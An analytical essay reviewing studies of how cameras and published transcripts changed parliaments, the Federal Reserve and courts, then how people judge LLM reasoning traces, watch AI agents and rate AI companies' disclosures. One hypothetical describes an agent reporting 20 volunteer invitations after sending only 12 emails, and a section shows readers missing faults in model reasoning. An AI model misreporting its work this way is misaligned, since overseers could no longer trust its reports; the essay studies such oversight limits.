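Members of a parliament might be more tempted than judges to perform for cameras. A judge can rule against someone without that person's agreement, but members of a parliament have to bargain with each other, and most of them also need votes. Central bankers don't face voters, but they have to settle on one interest rate, and they care what investors and other economists think of them. Researchers have studied how parliaments and central banks changed when outsiders could suddenly see their debates.

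### Finland's televised Thursdays

Members of Finland's parliament question government ministers for an hour on Thursdays. In April 1989 the public broadcaster began showing the full session on the first Thursday of each month, but it did not regularly show the others until 2007. For 18 years, the same politicians held the same kind of debate both with and without cameras. Nieminen, Simola and Tukiainen (2023) used this variation for a difference-in-differences comparison in *Effects of Increased Transparency on Political Divides and MP Behavior*. Their comparison is cleaner than the one Lopes could make in Brazil, where the court also televised the less-watched cases.

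The researchers measured division by how often a listener could guess a speaker's side from one two-word phrase, where chance alone would give 50 per cent. For left and right, the figure in question hours was about 51 per cent, similar to recent levels in the US Congress, and cameras did not noticeably change it. But the gap between government and opposition grew on the televised Thursdays after 1989. The difference between televised and untelevised Thursdays faded once the broadcaster showed every session, as one would expect if the cameras had caused the increase.

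Finnish governments often combine parties of the left and right, so a member can attack ministers for show without sounding more left-wing or right-wing. The finding isn't certain, though, because a second method of comparing the speeches did not detect the wider gap.

Nieminen and colleagues also found no change in the length of speeches or the number of interruptions, but neither result is very informative. Questions were limited to one minute, which members generally used up, so they could not speak for longer, as Brazil's justices had. The margin of error for interruptions runs from a fall of about a fifth to almost a doubling, so the debates may well have become more heated. Members spoke a little less often, giving between 0.11 and 0.14 fewer speeches per session, compared with an average of 0.76 in 1988.

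The researchers' evidence of a discipline effect is that attendance rose. Their attendance records begin in 2004, so they studied the change in 2007 instead of the one in 1989. Absences on the newly televised Thursdays fell by about 0.7 more per member per year than absences on first Thursdays, which had been televised all along. But there were more of the newly televised Thursdays, so members had more absences to cut. Across all members, average absences fell by about a third on both, from 3.7 to 2.5 a year on the newly televised Thursdays and from 1.5 to 1.0 on first Thursdays.

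In another sample, limited to members with absences, the newly televised Thursdays did improve more, by 25 per cent compared with 15. The broadcaster also started streaming every session online in 2007, which could have affected all Thursdays. Cameras may have improved attendance, but the evidence is weaker than the figure of 0.7 suggests.

### Emotion in the US Congress

C-SPAN, a cable network that covers public affairs, began showing debates in the US House of Representatives in 1979. The Senate did not admit cameras until 1986. Gennaro and Ash (2022), in *Televised Debates and Emotionality in Politics*, compared the two chambers and found that House speeches became more emotional relative to Senate speeches.

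Gennaro and Ash needed the Senate for comparison because the language of Congress was changing anyway. Their separate analysis of six million speeches, *Emotion and Reason in Political Language* (2022), found that emotional language had increased since the late 1970s. *Computational analysis of US Congressional speeches reveals a shift* (2024) dates a related decline in evidence-based language to the mid-1970s, several years before the House was televised. Anyone who looked only at the House before and after 1979 might blame C-SPAN for a trend that had already begun.

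In *The C-SPAN Effect*, Gennaro and Ash (2026) also compared House members with each other. Cable companies put C-SPAN on different channel numbers in different places, and people tend to watch low-numbered channels more. People in some districts therefore watched more C-SPAN for reasons unrelated to their representative. Members from those districts used more emotive language, especially where elections were competitive and they had the most to gain from impressing voters.

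C-SPAN had no measurable effect on how much legislative work these members did. If anything, they paid less attention to local concerns. This fits the theory of posturing better than the discipline effect, because members changed how they sounded without doing more for the people watching.

Evidence from other studies of parliaments is less certain. Mixon and his co-authors found that television was associated with longer sittings and more filibusters, the long speeches and other tactics that US senators use to delay a vote. Nieminen and colleagues say this work shows only an association. Senators may have filibustered more because conflict between the parties had increased, rather than because they were being filmed.

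Nieminen and colleagues give more weight to two recent papers. Yildirim (2020) found that politicians moved constituency matters into the televised sessions, and Cloléry (2023) found that they participated less. Yildirim's result doesn't necessarily conflict with the hint that C-SPAN reduced attention to local concerns, because a politician who saves a question about the local hospital for a televised session hasn't necessarily done any more for the hospital.

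For a paper published in 2012, Malesky, Schuler and Tran tested the effect of publicity on delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly. They chose delegates at random, and an online newspaper published profiles showing what those delegates did when the assembly questioned ministers. On average, the profiles made no difference. But profiled delegates from provinces with more internet access, where more people could read the profiles, took less part in the questioning.

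Vietnam has only one legal party, so a delegate who embarrasses a minister has more to fear from superiors than to gain from voters. China's judges also had reason to worry about superiors, and they seem to have treated women more fairly on camera. The difference may be that the judges' superiors wanted careful trials, while the delegates' superiors did not want ministers embarrassed. The Vietnamese result concerns a subgroup, so it deserves more caution than the finding of no average effect.

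### The transcripts that survived

The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee has 19 seats, seven for governors, who work in Washington, and 12 for the presidents of regional banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Greenspan revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later applied the same rule to new meetings.

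Before this, members believed that no outsider would ever read what they said, but from November 1993 they could expect it to be published. Closed meetings don't usually leave a full record, so researchers can rarely compare what the same people said in private with what they said for the public.

The meetings had two important discussions. In the first, members described the state of the economy, mostly from prepared notes. In the second, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the others responded.

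### Fewer open disagreements

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that FOMC members openly disagreed with Greenspan's proposals less often after 1993 than in the preceding years of their 1989 to 1997 sample, even after adjustments for economic conditions and forecasts. In a column quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?*, they suggested that publication may have let Greenspan's views dominate. The blogger also worried that interest rates ended up too low, which cannot be determined from a count of disagreements.

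*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) uses Meade's data to count disagreements among voting members in the 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992 and the 32 from 1994 to 1997.

| Type of disagreement | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Governors objecting in discussion | 17 | 5 |
| Presidents objecting in discussion | 31 | 22 |
| Governors voting against | 16 | 2 |
| Presidents voting against | 19 | 11 |

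The Fed already published votes before 1993, so the transcripts did not make a vote against Greenspan any more visible. Yet votes against him fell by 63 per cent, more than the 44 per cent fall in spoken objections. Perhaps members who no longer objected aloud felt that they should vote with him too. Or something else, such as new members or Greenspan's growing authority, may have reduced both.

Swank and colleagues checked whether the committee had easier decisions to make in the later years. That seems unlikely, since the committee changed interest rates ten times in those years, compared with five in the earlier period. Their check does not rule out the other explanations.

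### Separating preparation from conformity

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, began with a simple comparison of the meetings before and after November 1993. The later meetings were more like a series of prepared speeches. In the policy discussion, the average member spoke 30 per cent more words and used 45 per cent more numbers, but made 16 per cent fewer separate statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions.

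Besides having the usual weaknesses, this comparison is complicated by an unusual change in the transcripts. The Fed began lightly editing them after 1993 to make them easier to read, so they may omit some short remarks that people still made in the meetings.

The researchers therefore looked for a change that publication should cause but editing or the economy probably wouldn't. If members were reacting to their future readers, newcomers should have changed more than veterans, because reputations matter most for people with short track records.

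From 1989 to 1997, Hansen and colleagues followed the 19 members who were serving when the news broke. They used difference-in-differences, comparing each member with their own usual behavior and with colleagues at the same meeting. Before 1993, for example, each member used about eight numbers in a typical economic discussion. Afterwards, newcomers increased their use by about four more than colleagues with 20 more years of experience.

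The table shows how much more newcomers changed than those colleagues, as a percentage of the average before publication.

| Measure | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Separate statements | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |

In the economic discussion, newcomers also covered a wider range of topics than their colleagues, which suggests that they had prepared more. In the policy discussion, where they had to respond to Greenspan, they covered fewer topics and participated less. The researchers interpret the first change as discipline and the second as conformity. As Kogelmann would have expected, members reacted even though nobody outside would read their words for five years.

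The evidence for each effect has a weak point. For discipline, it is newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the news had broken in October 1990, when nothing had happened, newcomers' use of numbers there still appeared to rise by 48 per cent, although the estimate was so imprecise that it could easily be chance. Other signs of preparation are more convincing. Newcomers used more numbers in the policy discussion and spent more time on data after the real change, but not after the imaginary one.

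Hansen and colleagues studied conformity by using software to sort the members' words into topics, then working out which topics usually went with disagreement. By this measure, newcomers became slightly more likely than veterans to agree with Greenspan, by 3.5 per cent of the average. But the researchers found no clear difference between the two groups when they used Meade and Stasavage's record of who objected. Dissent may still have fallen overall, but it is less certain that concern for reputation caused the fall.

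### Why discipline might have won

A newcomer who quoted more statistics might have studied the data for a week or just added a few figures to sound prepared. Hansen and colleagues therefore tried to measure whether newcomers' remarks had become more useful to the rest of the committee.

The researchers measured influence using an idea from search engines, which rank a web page highly if other important pages link to it. A member counts as influential if colleagues, especially influential ones, later talk about the topics that member raised. After 1993, newcomers' influence from one meeting to the next rose relative to veterans'. Their influence on Greenspan rose by between 2 and 12 per cent, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. The researchers concluded that the gain from better preparation had probably outweighed the loss from conformity.

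Conformity could look like influence on this measure. If newcomers stick to topics that everybody is already discussing, and the committee returns to those topics at its next meeting, they will seem influential without having persuaded anyone. Another version avoids most of this problem by tracking topics from the economic discussion, where newcomers had become less like their colleagues, to the policy discussion later in the same meeting. Newcomers' influence on the whole committee also rose on this version, by 2 to 7 per cent, but the evidence that they influenced Greenspan was weak.

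The conclusion that discipline had the stronger effect is therefore reasonable but far from proven. Hansen and colleagues also say that greater influence alone does not show that monetary policy improved.

### Did the advice improve?

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to measure the quality of the advice. They collected 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Like Meade and Stasavage, they found less disagreement with the chair after 1993. The rate fell by about 10 percentage points from 29 per cent among governors, and by much less among presidents.

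They then built a mathematical model of the committee in which the economy needs either higher or lower interest rates, and each member has imperfect information about which. Members also lean towards high or low rates and want outsiders to think they are experts. The researchers estimated each of these from the members' recommendations, then calculated how often members would give the right advice with and without publication.

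Publication helped overall, making the advice more accurate in recessions but less accurate in booms. The main reason it helped was that members hid their leanings to look competent and unbiased. For example, regional presidents usually wanted higher rates than governors did, and this gap narrowed after 1993. Some of the disagreements that disappeared may therefore have been old preferences rather than useful doubts, in which case losing them did little harm.

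The public attention also had a drawback. Once presidents knew that outsiders would read their words, their recommendations depended more on unemployment in their own regions. In the model, this leads to more mistakes when some regions are doing much better than others. The presidents answer to local boards of directors rather than to voters.

Nobody can look up the correct interest rate for a meeting in 1985, so Iaryczower and colleagues infer what the economy needed from forecasts and from the recommendations themselves. Their results therefore depend on the model being roughly right. They also leave out any extra preparation that publication might have prompted, because they think members with large staffs were already well informed. They agree with Hansen and colleagues that publication probably did more good than harm, but for a different reason, so the two studies support that conclusion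 less strongly than two tests of the same explanation would.

### Effort, talk and decisions

Only the Federal Reserve studies say much about decisions. Finnish parties control their members' votes so tightly that Nieminen and colleagues studied speech instead.

| Institution | Effort | Talk | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish parliament | Attendance may have improved | Wider gap between government and opposition | Not measured |
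| US House | No effect on legislative work | More emotional | No direct evidence |
| Federal Reserve | Newcomers used more data | More scripted, with fewer objections | Better advice overall, according to one model |

The difference in effort between the House and the Fed may come from who was watching. The people who read five-year-old transcripts about interest rates are mostly specialists, who can tell whether a speaker understands the data. Someone watching C-SPAN at home may respond more to a passionate speech. No study has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, researchers at an AI company would prepare more carefully for logs that other researchers read closely than for a live stream that people mostly see in short clips.

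### Where the arguments went

Greenspan also predicted in 1993 that members would settle their positions in private talks before the meeting. Swank and colleagues think this happened, relying mainly on the account of Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002. Meyer wrote that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain what he wanted to do. Later, Greenspan discussed his plans with the governors as a group the day before the meeting. Meyer described that session as a real exchange of ideas, unlike the prepared presentations that followed.

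The regional presidents did not take part in these talks. If real debate had moved there, governors' objections in the transcripts should have fallen more than presidents'. Governors' spoken objections did fall more, by 71 per cent compared with 29 per cent for presidents.

This is suggestive, but Iaryczower and colleagues offer another explanation, that governors cared more about their reputations. Meyer joined the Fed after the transcripts became public, so he could not say from experience whether the private talks were new. Private talks also cannot explain everything that changed in the meeting room. When Hansen and colleagues left out all the governors except Greenspan, the differences between newcomers and veterans grew.

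The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, which restricts secret meetings of federal bodies, may have limited how far debate could move into private. The Fed's committee is not bound by the act but largely follows its rules, except that it keeps its meetings closed. According to Hansen and colleagues, this makes a secret meeting of the whole committee unlikely, though two members could still talk privately.

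The evidence from parliaments is more limited. Swank and colleagues say that Dutch politicians promise open debate before elections but return to bargaining in private once in government. This and the long lunches of European ministers make it plausible that politicians move their bargaining off camera when meetings are televised. But the studies of televised debates in Finland and the United States did not measure private bargaining, so they can't show whether it increased.

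Swank and colleagues also modeled how private talks would affect decisions. If every member attends the talks, the committee has the same information as in a closed meeting, and the public session is only for show. If some members are left out, the others may commit themselves before hearing what the excluded members know. In that case, opening the official meeting can lead to worse decisions than keeping it closed.

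The Bank of England separated private debate from public explanation. Its rate-setters argue freely on one day and read prepared statements on the next. In 2015 the bank promised to publish transcripts of the second day only, with an eight-year delay. Hansen and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement because it encourages people to prepare without discouraging them from thinking aloud. But readers can't compare the prepared statements with the argument that came before them.

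If an AI company had to publish its safety meetings, its managers could easily copy the Fed's governors and settle decisions beforehand, since they also work near each other and no sunshine law applies to them. Suppose that, the day before the recorded meeting, they agreed on a release date without the researcher who had run the safety tests. She could still raise her doubts on the record, but she would be asking her bosses to publicly reverse a decision.

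## What viewers and readers learn

Even if opening an institution changed nothing about how its members behaved, the public might still benefit by learning how it works, or might come away with a false picture of it. Knowledge, trust and the ability to spot a fault also don't always increase together. A woman who watches a trial may learn what the lawyers do and trust judges more, without noticing that this judge misread a date. Accountability relies heavily on people spotting faults, but researchers who study court audiences have mostly measured trust.

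### One minute of a court hearing

Justice Souter feared that the evening news would turn his questions into misleading clips. Justice Antonin Scalia said he would support cameras if they educated people, but he expected most viewers to see only unrepresentative 15- or 30-second excerpts.

*Cameras in the High Court* (Black, Owens and colleagues, 2023) tested how one short clip affects a judge's reputation. The researchers played 1,475 people 50 to 60 seconds of a real argument from the supreme court of Indiana or Minnesota, either as video or as audio only. In some clips a judge questioned a lawyer politely, and in others the same judge interrupted the same lawyer and seemed impatient. People then rated the judge's professionalism, ability and fairness, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score.

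People who watched the polite Indiana exchange rated the judge slightly higher (0.81) than those who only listened (0.77). In Minnesota, watching made no difference. Indiana's cameras cut to whoever was speaking, while Minnesota's single camera showed the whole bench from a distance. But the cases and judges also differed, so the camera work may not be the reason.

The content of the clip mattered more. Support for both judges was 0.81 among viewers of the polite exchanges, but among viewers of the tense exchanges it was 0.73 in Indiana and 0.68 in Minnesota. Tense exchanges also lowered support among people who only listened, so the camera wasn't the cause. Black and colleagues still worry about cameras because they expect television editors to choose the tense moments.

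These lower scores don't mean that viewers had spotted a fault. Black and colleagues describe the judges' conduct as fairly typical, and a judge may press a lawyer hard to test an argument. Some viewers may have mistaken thoroughness for hostility, while others may have reasonably disliked a rude judge. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no independent measure of how well the judges were doing their job.

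### Why other studies found little effect

In *Do the Audio and Video from Public Hearings Impact High Court Legitimacy?*, Stone and Ziegler (2026) ran two survey experiments comparing transcripts, audio and video of short excerpts from real American and British cases. They found no evidence that the medium changed people's view of a court's legitimacy, roughly its right to decide even when people dislike the result. Accounting for the judges' emotions and the participants' politics did not change this finding.

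This conflicts less with the earlier experiment than it appears to, because Stone and Ziegler varied the medium, while the biggest differences in the earlier experiment came from the content. Stone and Ziegler also asked about courts rather than individual judges.

That second difference seems important, because Black, Johnson and colleagues, in *Legitimacy, Trust, and Cameras in the U.S. Supreme Court*, also report whether the same 1,475 people thought courts can usually be trusted to make the right decisions for the country. Viewers in Indiana averaged 0.68 after either clip. Viewers in Minnesota averaged 0.68 after the polite clip and 0.63 after the tense one, a gap that could be due to chance. A minute of bad temper can apparently damage one judge's reputation without much affecting that of courts.

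The same chapter describes a 2012 experiment in which politics students read or heard part of a US Supreme Court argument. Their support for the court was about the same either way, even when the extract included Scalia calling an argument "idiotic". However, only 116 students finished the survey, spread across five groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

A longer visit had a larger effect. When a federal appeals court held hearings at Utah State University, Cann and Goelzhauser (2023), in *The Impact of Oral Argument Attendance*, randomly chose about half of 248 students to attend a session with two cases. Both groups filled in a survey. On a scale from 0 to 1, perceived legitimacy averaged 0.60 among students who attended and 0.48 among the rest. Those who attended were also more inclined to think that judges decide cases by law rather than politics.

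Cann and Goelzhauser base their prediction on a theory in which robes, a raised bench and respectful forms of address increase support even among people who don't follow the proceedings. They measured attitudes but did not test whether students understood the cases or whether politics had in fact influenced the judges, so students could have gained trust without learning anything about how courts work.

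Video may also change which facts people use. Black and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by James Druckman in which people watched or listened to the 1960 presidential debate between Kennedy and Nixon. Those who watched relied more on their impressions of the candidates' personalities, while those who listened relied more on the issues. People who watch a court on video might similarly remember that a judge was impatient and forget what he was asking about.

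### How true footage gives a false picture

People can draw the wrong conclusion from genuine footage if they don't know how it was chosen. From 1991, news organisations could ask to film civil cases in the Ninth Circuit, and the judges could refuse. Between 1991 and 2005, judges refused more often when the members of a panel held very different views on law and policy, according to the political scientist Christopher Kromphardt in Good Authority's *The 9th Circuit live-streams all of its arguments. Will that spread?* (2022). He thinks the judges may have feared that their differences would look political.

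Imagine that broadcasters ask to film 100 cases, half with like-minded panels and half with divided ones. The like-minded panels accept 40 requests and the divided panels 25. Someone who watched all 65 broadcasts would see a like-minded panel 62 per cent of the time, instead of 50. This viewer would overestimate how much the judges agree, even though every broadcast was accurate and complete.

The Ninth Circuit removed this problem when it began streaming all its ordinary arguments, but viewers still choose what to watch. Kromphardt notes that cases involving famous people, such as Hillary Clinton, can attract tens of thousands of viewers.

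In England, broadcasters, more than the courts, decided which sentencing remarks viewers saw. Since July 2022 they have been able to film judges explaining sentences in the Crown Court, which handles serious crimes. The aim is to help the public understand how judges reach their decisions, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Broadcasting of sentencing remarks in the Crown Court*. *Broadcasting from UK courts* (Smith, Reardon and colleagues, 2024) examined the first year. Thousands of cases were eligible, but broadcasters made only 34 requests, and the courts refused one.

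More than half of the 33 filmed sentencings appeared in none of the main television news bulletins, and only eight appeared in all of them. The judges spoke for 10 to 55 minutes, but the bulletins tended to use 30 seconds or less, much as Scalia had predicted. The 14 hours of footage average about 25 minutes per case, so a 30-second clip would contain about 2 per cent of a typical explanation. Many clips featured graphic details of the crime or the judge's most emotional phrases, which reveal little about how the judge chose the length of the sentence.

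Two thirds of the offences were homicides, which make up a tiny fraction of all crime. Theft, fraud and drug dealing appeared rarely or never. Someone who watched all 14 hours could learn a lot about how judges sentence killers and still badly overestimate the usual sentence for a crime.

All 33 recordings went on YouTube, where most received between 20,000 and 35,000 views. A viewer who suspects that a clip is misleading can check it against the full speech, but the recordings can't show the thousands of cases that nobody filmed. Smith and colleagues studied the broadcasts, not the audience, so they can't say how many viewers were misled. Newspapers have always favored murders too, so the cameras may not have made the public's picture of crime any worse.

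The Minnesota scores give a rough idea of how much the choice of clips could change a judge's average score. Suppose that 90 per cent of a judge's exchanges are polite and each viewer sees one clip. If the clips are chosen at random, the average will be about 0.80. If editors pick tense exchanges for 80 per cent of the clips, the average will fall to about 0.71, although the judge has behaved in the same way.

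### Does reading a model's reasoning help?

A reasoning trace gives readers much more information than a 30-second clip, but it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. Even an accurate trace is of limited use to readers who can't tell a good argument from a bad one.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on 125 people who had finished high school. Each person saw eight science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Half of the answers were wrong. Most participants couldn't easily solve the problems, and they earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong. The researchers randomly divided them into five groups of 25, and each group saw different material alongside the answers.

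| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read a full trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, so their overall accuracy rose from 54 to 60 per cent. That is more favorable than the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. But reading the trace did not help people catch mistakes, which an outsider checking a company's model would most need to do.

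Arguments for and against the answer look more promising, since people who read them accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

People's feeling that they understood was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. When they said a trace had helped them see how the model reached its answer, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. Most of the answers whose traces they found unhelpful were wrong, so their confusion was a useful warning. A company that tidied up its traces for the public might remove that warning.

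Tidying up reasoning traces can still help readers. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found DeepSeek R1's raw traces harder to understand than summaries or explanations written afterwards. Making a trace easier to read could help readers understand the argument but make them worse at noticing that it is wrong. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites earlier work in which highlighting parts of a model's reasoning helped people recognise right answers but could also make wrong ones persuasive.

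*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people checked solutions written by OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats, some with a single error inserted. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people found the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time and wrongly reported an error in 8 per cent of sound solutions. When the solution began with a plan and then carried it out, they found only 57 per cent of the errors and wrongly reported one in 19 per cent of sound solutions.

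Lim and colleagues emphasize that the format people liked best was not the one that helped them most. The planned format was the most popular, but only 13 people chose it, compared with 11 for plain steps, so that difference means little. The difference in how many errors people found is more striking, and suggests that headings and plans can make reasoning look organised without making it easier to check.

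These readers had an easier task than Palod and colleagues' participants. The solutions they read averaged fewer than four steps, and the researchers asked them to look for the faulty one. Someone reading the log of an AI system that has worked all day would have thousands of steps to check and might not suspect anything was wrong.

### The faults people miss

The type of fault also matters. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one example of a model's moral judgement about a situation in a picture, along with its reasoning. The researchers left the reasoning intact in some examples and, in the others, removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

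When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69 per cent of people noticed a contradiction and 66 per cent an invented detail, but only 39 per cent noticed a missing step. Some of those 39 per cent were probably guessing, since 16 per cent also reported an error in sound reasoning. Missing steps, the fault people noticed least, were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined reasoning that models had produced without tampering.

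People trusted the model more when they agreed with its verdict. Average trust also fell from 3.2 to 2.2 on a seven-point scale when the model had invented a detail, but only to 2.9 when a step was missing from its reasoning.

The researchers also varied the tone. Compared with neutral wording, confident phrases such as "without doubt" reduced the odds that people would report an error by about 40 per cent. The phrases had almost no effect on how much people said they trusted the model, so a survey of trust alone would not have detected the harm.

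Selected footage misleads partly because viewers have trouble noticing what it leaves out. Someone watching a clip of a murder sentencing can see the judge contradict himself, but nothing in the clip reminds them of all the shoplifters sentenced that week.

### Questions a disclosure did not answer

A public record can also omit what its readers most want to know. *Is This Not Enough?* compares what Canada's immigration department disclosed about its system for sorting visitor visa applications with the questions applicants asked online. The system can find simple applications eligible without a human decision, but only officers can refuse an application.

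The department published a risk assessment with 65 questions, only nine of which required a detailed written answer. It also published a review by Canada's National Research Council, which praised the department for using a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple tests. The department had kept this type of model partly because it is easier to explain than the alternatives. The documents describe bias tests, audit trails and retraining every three months, but they give little detail about which facts make an application simple or complex.

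The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about moving to or visiting Canada. About 5 per cent of the posts dealt specifically with visitor visas. In these, people wanted to know how much money was enough, how long they would have to wait and whether a US visa would speed things up. One person described a friend who had been refused permission to change planes in Canada because of insufficient funds, despite having C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours.

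Applicants couldn't find answers to these questions in the official documents, so they compared cases. When the government's estimated wait reached 400 days, someone who had received a decision after 270 cited that as evidence that others might hear sooner than estimated. Comparing cases works best for people with common problems. It can also spread false theories about what the officers want, and the researchers warn that applicants may misrepresent themselves to fit those theories.

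An auditor could learn a fair amount from the documents and might reasonably trust the system more, but an applicant still couldn't use them to tell whether a refusal was a mistake. The study doesn't show that better disclosure about the algorithm would have solved this, because many of the questions were about refusals, which officers decide. A letter explaining which requirement an applicant had failed to meet, and by how much, would probably have helped more.

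The evidence is also limited because Reddit users aren't typical of all applicants, and the researchers didn't test whether people who read the official documents understood the system better than those who didn't. The study shows that the government and the applicants were concerned with different questions, but not how often this happens with other public systems.

### Watching AI agents at work

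The AI Village lets people watch AI agents work instead of reading an official description. Viewers can learn things that a test score would not show, such as whether an agent tries something new or repeats the same mistake when a website rejects its form.

However, they can see only a little of it. More than 15 agents working eight hours a day produce at least 120 hours of daily activity. Someone who follows one agent for an hour sees less than 1 per cent of that, and a ten-minute highlights video would show about 0.1 per cent.

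Highlights leave out most of the ordinary work, which viewers need to see to judge how capable the agents are. Suppose the agents complete 30 of 100 tasks, and the organisers write accurately about six successes and two entertaining failures. A reader who took these stories as typical would think the agents succeed 75 per cent of the time. If the organisers wrote just as accurately about one success and seven failures, the same reader would estimate about 13 per cent.

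Faults can be hard to spot even on the live stream. If an agent reports that it has invited 20 volunteers to a park cleanup but has sent only 12 emails, viewers can easily see the report, but nothing on the screen shows that eight emails are missing. To notice, a viewer would have to suspect a problem and count the emails, much as readers in Park and colleagues' experiment had to think of a step that wasn't there.

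Researchers with access to the project's transcripts can check this more easily by searching for every promised email and counting how many the agents sent. The organisers could also publish a few randomly chosen hours with each set of highlights. Few people would watch those hours, but a journalist could use them to check whether the highlights were typical.

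## How AI companies respond to being watched

Like the organisers of the AI Village, AI developers decide which parts of their work to describe. Public pressure could lead a developer to run more safety tests, or only to write more about the tests it already runs. Outsiders can count disclosures but can rarely see what a company would have done unobserved, so most of the evidence is about what companies write.

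### Scoring companies on openness

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies' disclosures since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The researchers ask 100 questions about each company's main model and award points for adequate disclosures. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 questions about what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about what happens once people use it.

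The Index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by some of the Index's authors. Changes to the Index, rather than greater secrecy, explain part of the decline.

The researchers rewrote the questions for the first time in 2025. They merged some and added others, such as whether a company reports how much its training data overlaps with the tests used to measure the model. The overlap matters because a model that saw the answers during training can score well without having the ability being tested. No company answered this question adequately. Because the questions changed, a company that disclosed the same things in both years could have lost points.

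The 2025 edition also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored in the bottom half. Without them the average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the fall. That comparison is still imperfect because the 2025 edition leaves out five of the 14 developers that sent in reports for 2024.

A third change was that two companies in the table below did not write their own reports for the 2025 edition, so the researchers had to look for those companies' disclosures themselves. Every company in the table had written its own report for the 2024 edition.

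| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Wrote its own report for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | −5 | No |
| Google | −6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | −29 | Yes |
| Mistral | −37 | No |

The lack of a report may explain much of the fall in Mistral's score, but it can't be the only cause. Anthropic also had no report and lost only 5 points, while Meta had one and lost 29.

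Some companies disclosed less than before. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. These cases are better evidence of growing secrecy than the average score, because they don't depend on how the researchers worded their questions.

### Openness or paperwork

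The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 to 58 between the first two editions, after the researchers started asking companies to submit reports. On average, each company published new information on 16.6 of the 100 questions. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the Index contributed to this improvement, which is plausible because the companies wrote the reports at the researchers' request. But a company can disclose how many chips it uses to train its models without changing how it trains them. Several companies added information by stating that they did not use human labor to create training data.

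Many of the questions concern whether a company has disclosed something, not whether what it disclosed is any good. One is whether it discloses its risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which it would act. A company could earn credit for publishing a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it, while a more cautious company that kept its threshold private would earn none.

Only one of the 100 questions is about whether a company releases its model's weights for anyone to download. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all do this, which lets outsiders study their models in ways that no report allows, yet they averaged only 30 points. Stanford HAI defends treating open weights and transparency as separate things, arguing that someone who downloads a model still can't tell how much computing power went into it or how the company assessed its risks.

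Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on companies' effort. Companies that write their own reports score much higher, although they may also have less to hide. A high score can still reflect real openness. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it and to give outside parties such as auditors access to it. IBM and the other two companies in the top three sell mainly to businesses, which may insist on documentation that chatbot users never ask for.

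Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a public score might improve the worst disclosures but give companies little reason to go much further. Five companies are too few to establish this, especially since Meta's score halved in a year.

### What system cards leave out

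Developers report many test results in their system cards and similar documents. Wan and colleagues found that outsiders often can't make much use of these results, because companies say too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. Only some companies let outside evaluators test a model before its release. Transparency advocates criticised Google's late report on Gemini 2.5, which also led British lawmakers to question whether the company had kept its public commitments.

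Readers can check whether a card contains a result, but it is harder for them to judge whether the result supports the company's conclusion. METR has made that judgment for several of Anthropic's risk reports, which are longer documents about whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. METR (2025) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by a model before Anthropic published it. METR asked for more evidence, and Anthropic revised the report several times during the review. METR also considered the redactions in the public version justified on balance.

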